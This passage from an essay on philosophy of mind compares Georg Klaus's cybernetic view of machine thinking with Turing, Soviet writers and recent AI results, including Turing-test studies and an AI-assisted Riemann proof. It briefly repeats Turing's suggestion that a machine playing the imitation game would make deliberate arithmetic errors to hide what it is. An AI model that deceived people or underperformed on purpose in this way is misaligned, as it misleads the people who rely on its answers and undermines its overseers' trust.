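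Franz reports that Klaus also discussed a "man-machine symbiosis" in terms of play, in which the two might work together or even compete. The theory of signs implies that, in the puzzle, the human partner has to decide that S stands for the small disc, state which position is the goal and read the answer as instructions for moving real discs. The machine does everything in between. The human share takes a minute for a puzzle, but in research it may be most of the work, because somebody has to see which of the machine's many results are worth keeping.

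### How far the limits moved

The limits Klaus had set in 1961 shifted. An automaton that corrects its model after failures works by trial and error, which Klaus regarded as the method of creative work. He also hoped for machines that would try out symbols far beyond the human range. Together, these passages leave no good reason to exclude machines from discovery. The machine still lacks content, so the boundary now lies between handling signs and understanding them.

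This was a shift rather than a reversal, because the known passages of 1961 had not ruled out machine creativity for good. The shift is inferred from several books and editions, one of them known here only through Franz's paraphrase. Klaus does not state outright in any of the passages Franz quotes that a machine can do creative work.

### Whether a model amounts to understanding

The program for the puzzle would run unchanged if its letters stood for three crates in three loading bays, where a heavier crate must not stand on a lighter one. The two tasks are isomorphic, and nothing in the lower-grade machine ties its model to discs. This supports Klaus's view that the machine handles signs without their content.

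A higher-grade machine that moves real discs is a harder case, because the discs correct its model. Klaus proposed a discipline called sigmatics to study the direct connection between a sign and the thing it refers to, separately from the thought the sign expresses. In these terms, the machine's signs refer to discs, but the machine has no concept of a disc. Someone who defines understanding as the ability to predict and act successfully would still credit it with a little understanding, since it can predict what happens when it puts one disc on another, though not that a disc dropped on its edge will roll. On that definition understanding comes in degrees, which a strict division between two kinds of sign does not allow. Klaus softened the division slightly in *Kybernetik und Erkenntnistheorie*, where he argued that even a sign in a purely abstract game has a meaning, which is to be part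 of the game.

An inner model is much weaker evidence of consciousness. Consciousness may well require one, but having one is not enough to make a system conscious. Steinbuch's definition requires a model of the outside world but not of the system itself, and anyone could carry out the search through the 27 positions with slips of paper. Klaus also ascribed inner models to organisms in general, many of which may not be conscious. Adding self-reference, which Günther had considered important, does not settle the matter either, because a machine that records its own failed moves already refers to itself in a small way.

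### Fuchs-Kittowski's case against equating people with automata

Klaus Fuchs-Kittowski, whose critical review of the 1961 book never appeared, has argued at length that people are not automata. In *On the Categories of Possibility, Limiting Conditions and the Qualitative Development Stages*, an essay for Engels's 200th birthday, he argues that a learning automaton such as a self-driving vehicle receives its information and values from outside, whereas in living things they have to arise within. *Against the Power of Computers and the Destruction of Reason* is his essay for the 100th birthday of Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chat program Eliza. In it he describes the computer as transforming information and the human being as creating it, and he denies that data processing, even by artificial neural networks, adds anything fundamentally new to the input. He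 also fears that people who regard human beings as machines will treat them as such.

Fuchs-Kittowski does not discuss Georg Klaus in either essay. His opponents are Herbert Simon, who classed ants, computers and people together as information-processing systems, and later writers such as Hans Moravec and Daniel Dennett. Klaus had also compared people with machines, but he did not equate them. Fuchs-Kittowski proposes coupling machines that process the form of information with people who grasp its meaning, which comes close to the "symbiosis".

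The argument about values still applies to Klaus's automata. Steinbuch's system chooses the action that brings the "wanted" reaction, and in the puzzle the designer wants the discs on C. Improving the model changes how the machine works toward this goal but not the goal itself. The argument about information is weaker. The higher-grade machine learned the forbidden pairings from the discs, not from its designer, and people also get much of their information from outside. The seven-move solution follows from the rules, but a theorem also follows from its axioms, and mathematicians still count its proof as a discovery.

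### The turn of 1971

The political climate changed before anyone had resolved these questions. After Erich Honecker replaced Walter Ulbricht as party leader in 1971, Thiel recalls, philosophers announced that psychoanalysis and cybernetics had finally turned out to be pseudosciences. Thiel was a loyal pupil of Klaus and gives no source for this statement, but other evidence confirms the change of mood. According to Baker, Klaus was accused of replacing Marxism-Leninism with cybernetics because he habitually restated Marxist concepts in cybernetic terms. Liggieri adds that cybernetics was also blamed for economic failures.

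None of these complaints concerned what a machine can do, and research on the question continued under other names. In the preface to his 1971 textbook, Klix noted that the word "cybernetics" hardly appeared in the book, although cybernetics had guided all of it. His research group dropped the word from its name in 1972. Klaus, by then bedridden and dictating his work, kept using it. He published the passage comparing a machine's fixed model with knowledge before experience in a 1973 book on cybernetics, a year before his death.

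## Klaus compared with Turing and with Soviet writers

The English mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging machine thought by behaviour alone in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), more than twenty years before Klaus's last books. He considered "machine" and "think" too vague for a direct answer to whether machines can think, so he replaced the question with a game.

### The imitation game

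In Turing's imitation game, a man and a woman answer typed questions from an interrogator in another room, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then gave the man's part to a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. In a later version of the question, the machine's opponent is a man. Typing hides looks and voices, which Turing thought had nothing to do with intellect.

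One of Turing's sample questions asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. After about thirty seconds, the witness answers 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing doesn't remark on the error, but he later explains that a machine playing the game would make mistakes on purpose, because perfect arithmetic would give it away. Another question is a chess problem with king and rook against a bare king, the ending that Torres Quevedo's machine could win. Both tasks are schematic work in Klaus's sense. The interrogator also asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, which is not schematic work, and the witness declines to write it.

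Turing treated success in the game as sufficient for thought but not necessary. A man pretending to be a computer would fail at once because of his slow arithmetic, but nobody would conclude that he could not think. A machine might likewise think, but so differently from a person that it would lose.

Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer with a store of about 10⁹ binary digits would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. This is a modest standard, since an interrogator who guesses is right half the time. He also expected that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without anyone contradicting them.

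Turing admitted only digital computers to the game, but he did not regard this as a real restriction because one digital computer, with enough storage and speed, can imitate any machine that moves between distinct states. The material doesn't matter either. Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, planned in the nineteenth century but never finished, would have run on wheels and cards, so Turing called the use of electricity in both nerves and computers a very superficial similarity. Kolman relied on that similarity four years later. Klaus, with his interest in isomorphism, was closer to Turing on this point.

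### Klaus and Turing point by point

Klaus's division between schematic and creative work depends on the exact idea of an algorithm that Turing provided in 1936, when he described an abstract machine that reads and writes symbols according to a fixed table of rules. It is uncertain whether Klaus ever discussed Turing's 1950 paper. He could have read it in English, and his 1958 article for *Einheit* raised the same question. But in Segal's account, Klaus argued there from computing speeds, Sputnik and Shannon's theory, not from the imitation game. Segal's list of the foreign authors whom East German cyberneticians used includes Ashby, Steinbuch and the physicist Léon Brillouin, but not Turing. There is no sign of a debate between Klaus and Turing.

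Turing set a single task, open conversation, which can draw on almost any human ability, whereas Klaus looked at separate mental functions and asked which of them follow rules. By Klaus's account, a pocket calculator therefore does some mental work, although it would fail Turing's test immediately.

They also differed on whether good answers show understanding. Turing compared the game to an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a pupil understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, an examiner asks a witness who has written "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day" whether "a winter's day" would do as well. The witness replies that it would scan, but that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. The examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, and the witness answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Turing thought that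 anyone who heard a machine continue to answer this well would stop calling it an easy trick.

If computers handle only operative signs, as Klaus held, no number of such answers would give the signs content. His view explains how a child can multiply correctly without thinking of 27 objects. But an examiner may change the subject at any moment, so rules that always produced a sensible reply would have to cover winter, Christmas and flattery. Anyone who still denied that the machine understood would need to explain what content adds to the ability to reply sensibly on any subject. Klaus's idea of a direct connection between signs and things suggests one answer, because a machine that only exchanges typed messages has no direct contact with the things it discusses.

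Klaus and Turing held similar views on novelty. Ada Lovelace had written in 1842 that Babbage's engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing replied that her evidence gave her no reason to expect originality but did not rule it out. He doubted that anyone could be certain that his own original work had not grown out of what he had been taught. He added that machines often surprised him. He thought that people who denied that machines can surprise us were assuming that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. He conceded that a critic could credit the surprise to the human observer, which leads back to the question of consciousness.

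Turing also recommended giving a learning machine a random element. His example was the search for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. Counting up from 51 takes 31 tries to reach 81, the only solution. Picking at random, with repeats allowed, would take 149 tries on average. Random search does better when there are many solutions but a systematic search might begin in a long stretch without any. Turing thought learning was probably like this.

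Klaus, who traced everything fundamentally new to trial and error, could have accepted all of this. Turing said more than Klaus about why some people's trials are better than others'. Logic permits many next steps at each stage of an argument, and he wrote that the choice among them separates "a brilliant and a footling reasoner". A teacher could supply rules for choosing, or the machine could form them from its own experience.

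Turing became interested in learning when he calculated how long it would take to write a program of 10⁹ digits. He wrote about a thousand digits a day, so sixty people would need about fifty years. He proposed instead to program something like a child's mind and educate it. A reward makes the machine more likely to repeat its last action, and a punishment makes it less likely. Rewards and punishments carry little information, so the teacher also needs a language for giving orders. Turing tried this with one machine and taught it a few things, but he considered his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

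Rewards and punishments alone don't give a machine an inner model on which it can test an action before taking it. Klaus's higher grade of automaton is closer to planning in this respect. But both men had to explain how a machine that follows rules can change them. Turing answered that the rules that change are less fundamental than those that govern the change, and cited the American constitution as a parallel. In the Towers of Hanoi, the procedure for recording failures stays the same while the list of forbidden moves grows.

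Turing answered the objection from consciousness least fully. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had argued in 1949 that no machine equals a brain until it writes a sonnet because of emotions it has felt, and knows that it has written it. Turing replied that if only inner feeling proves thought, nobody can know that anyone else thinks. People avoid this conclusion by "the polite convention that everyone thinks", and he saw no reason not to extend the convention to a machine that answers as well as a person. But people also have evidence that others think, because others have the same kind of body and history as they do, which a machine does not share. For a materialist like Klaus, whether something is conscious depends on how its matter has developed, and a convention can't settle that. Turing granted that there is some mystery about consciousness, but thought he could answer his question without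 solving it.

### Kolmogorov's lecture of 1961

Turing's paper came out in Russian in 1960 as a small book, *Can a Machine Think?*, edited by the logician Sofya Yanovskaya. The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, the most eminent Soviet scientist to take up the question, gave the lecture "Automata and Life" at Moscow State University on 6 April 1961. A colleague wrote it up for a wider public, and the text appears in *Cybernetics Expected and Cybernetics Unexpected* (1968), a collection edited by Berg, Kolman and Pekelis.

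Kolmogorov counted himself among the cyberneticians who see no limits in principle. He argued that a human being is a material system of finite complexity, and that a great number of elements that each do only arithmetic can together acquire qualitatively new properties. He also proposed defining thinking by what a system does. For example, one might say that any material system thinks if one can discuss problems of science or literature with it intelligently. It follows that people could in principle build a thinking being.

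The claim about new properties fit dialectical materialism, which held that quantitative changes become qualitative ones. The definition is easier to attack, because a critic can accept that man is finite and material and still deny that conversation proves thought. Kolmogorov defended it much as Turing had defended his game, arguing that without objective definitions of will, thought and emotion, nobody can answer a solipsist, who believes that only his own mind exists.

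He thought Turing's question was simpler than his own and no worse, but too narrow. A highly organised being need not resemble a human and might even look like mould spread over a rock. An interrogator would easily tell such a being from a person, but that would not show whether it thinks.

Kolmogorov also rejected the argument that machines have a mathematical limit because some problems have no algorithm. People who use it, he said, imagine a human mind that can answer any question and calculate without end, and by that standard no human being thinks either. The practical difficulty is finite numbers that are too large. Three switches have 2³ = 8 settings. If each setting may turn a lamp on or leave it off, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible circuits, and a patient person could list them all. Five switches allow 2³² = 4,294,967,296 circuits. The 10¹¹⁸ lines of a chess game are too many for either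 people or machines to go through, so they don't show a difference between the two.

Kolmogorov was much less impressed by the machines of his time. Some computers "composed" by storing a large number of songs, say seventy, and starting from the first four notes of one. The machine found the places where those notes occurred, chose one at random, added the note that followed there, and repeated the search with the latest four notes. Matching only two notes at a time would produce a jumble, while matching seven would copy one song to the end, because two songs hardly ever share seven notes in a row. Kolmogorov objected that nobody yet understood how beings who want music differ from beings who do not, and that without this knowledge such programs model only externals. So although his own definition rested on behaviour, he was not satisfied with just any imitation.

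### The replies

Kirtchik (2023) writes in *The Soviet scientific programme on AI* that the prevailing view among Soviet scientists and philosophers, held by both supporters and critics of cybernetics, was that computers are tools to think with and do not themselves think. They argued repeatedly that machines can calculate but cannot create, and that human thought comes from the collective activity of many generations, not from the chemistry of the brain. Kirtchik cites Berg and Kolman's 1963 collection *The Possible and the Impossible in Cybernetics* for a premise behind both arguments, that people make computers, which then work strictly by the rules of mathematics and logic.

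Kolman answered Kolmogorov in an essay that the 1968 volume prints under the heading "Machine cannot live, and mold cannot think!" He began with Julien Offray de La Mettrie, the eighteenth-century physician who wrote *Man a Machine*. Kolman argued that La Mettrie was right that living bodies obey physical laws, but wrong to think that they obey no others. Evolution made human beings from living cells, while human labour made machines from valves and transistors. A machine forms hypotheses, he argued, only because somebody programmed it to. He quoted Kolmogorov, who had himself written in an encyclopaedia article on cybernetics that machines carry out auxiliary operations for purposes that people set.

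Kolmogorov and Kolman each accused the other's side of settling the question by definition. Kolmogorov complained of people who define "machine" so that it can never reproduce or set itself a task. Kolman replied that anyone who stretches words far enough can prove that a dog is a chair, because both have four legs. He was right about stretching words, but his own side used "machine" so narrowly that no discovery could ever show that a machine thinks. In their 1968 foreword, Berg and colleagues wrote that if science one day grew artificial organisms with a mental life, there would hardly be any reason to call them machines.

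Kolman accepted that scientists might one day describe emotion and will formally, and that machines could then reproduce them, but he insisted that this was a hypothesis and far from reality. His more lasting objection was that a machine's actions remain merely physical until a person interprets them.

The engineer and science-fiction writer Anatoly Dneprov turned this objection into a story in 1961, which Kirtchik retells. Some 1,400 young mathematicians in a stadium pass zeros and ones to each other for several hours by fixed rules. They then learn that they have translated a phrase from Portuguese without noticing. The game's organiser concludes that machines can't think. The American philosopher John Searle published a similar thought experiment, the Chinese room, in 1980. Dneprov's story shows that the parts of a system can process a sentence without understanding it, but not that the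 whole system lacks understanding, since no single nerve cell in a Portuguese speaker's brain understands Portuguese either.

### Ilyenkov's argument from society

In a 1966 passage that Kirtchik quotes, the philosopher Evald Ilyenkov wrote that Western engineers and mathematicians were entangled in the problem of man and machine because they did not know how to pose it "as a social problem". He thought the underlying problem was the relation between people, which machines and the rest of material civilisation mediate.

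Ilyenkov started from the premise that a child learns to think by taking part in activities that other people have already shaped, using tools and words that carry the experience of earlier generations. He saw thinking as something a person does within this shared life. On this view, thinking requires a brain, but a brain doesn't think on its own, just as a hand doesn't write on its own. Copying a brain in valves would therefore copy the organ without reproducing the activity. Timashov writes in *Gilbert Simondon and Evald Ilyenkov on humanism and technocracy* that Ilyenkov regarded technology mainly as a means to goals that a society sets for itself.

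This is a better argument than Kolman's contrast between cells and transistors, because it gives a reason why origin matters. But it rules out an isolated device more clearly than one that people teach and work with. Turing had already proposed to educate his machine, and he cited the deaf and blind writer Helen Keller as proof that teaching needs only two-way communication. Ilyenkov later took a close interest in a Soviet school for deaf-blind children and drew a different lesson. The children there learnt to use things like spoons together with an adult before they learnt language. If he was right about the order, typed messages are not enough to teach a machine to think, but a robot that took part in practical life might still meet his conditions.

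### Klaus's place in the dispute

Klaus's method was closest to Kolmogorov's. Both described mental abilities as functions that different materials might carry out, and both expected mathematics to cover changes of quality. Klaus's later hope for machines that play with symbols on a superhuman scale fits poorly with the Soviet claim that machines cannot create. But he would have had difficulty accepting Kolmogorov's definition of thinking, because on Klaus's theory of signs a system could discuss literature while handling only the operative side of the words. On this point he agreed with Kolman and Dneprov.

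Klaus had least in common with Ilyenkov. Klaus looked for the basis of thought in an inner model, which a single organism or automaton can have, and Ilyenkov would have said that the basis lay elsewhere.

### The machines of 2025 and 2026

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran Turing's game with current programs in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). In their study, 126 students and 158 people recruited online played 1,023 games. In each, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. Jones and Bergen instructed some programs to play a shy young person who knew internet slang. They included Eliza, Weizenbaum's chat program from the 1960s, to check whether the interrogators were paying attention.

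| Program | Interrogator chose the program as human | Interrogator was right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing a character | 73% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1, playing a character | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-4.5, no character | 36% | 64% |
| Eliza | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o, no character | 21% | 79% |

GPT-4.5 did far better than Turing's forecast required, though about 25 years late. Even when it had no character to play, interrogators identified it correctly less than 70 per cent of the time. The result disproves any claim that a machine could never hold an ordinary short conversation as a person does. The study is weaker evidence of understanding, because five minutes leave little time for questioning as searching as the examination about the sonnet.

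Mathematics is the better test of novelty. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI model Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the communities around Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

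Checking such a proof is schematic work, but finding it was creative by Klaus's definition, because it was new and nobody had a rule for producing it. Mathematicians could in principle have listed all possible Lean proofs in order of length until one worked, but this would have been as infeasible as listing all chess games. The proof therefore refutes the Soviet argument that computers can only reproduce existing patterns, unless a critic credits everything new in it to Alpöge. His own account makes that implausible. He guided the approach, but Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

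Neither result is evidence about consciousness. The interrogators judged messages and Lean checked a proof, and the outcomes would have been the same whether or not the program felt anything. The results therefore add nothing to Turing's reply to Jefferson's demand that a machine should write because of what it feels.

The argument from society can also still be made, although its defenders now have more to explain. Claude learnt from an enormous amount of human writing, and the problem it helped to solve came from a human mathematician. A follower of Ilyenkov could say that Alpöge was thinking with a new instrument made from other people's thought. An opponent could answer that people also learn mathematics from what others have written, and that a system that adds a major theorem to mathematics takes part in the shared activity Ilyenkov described.
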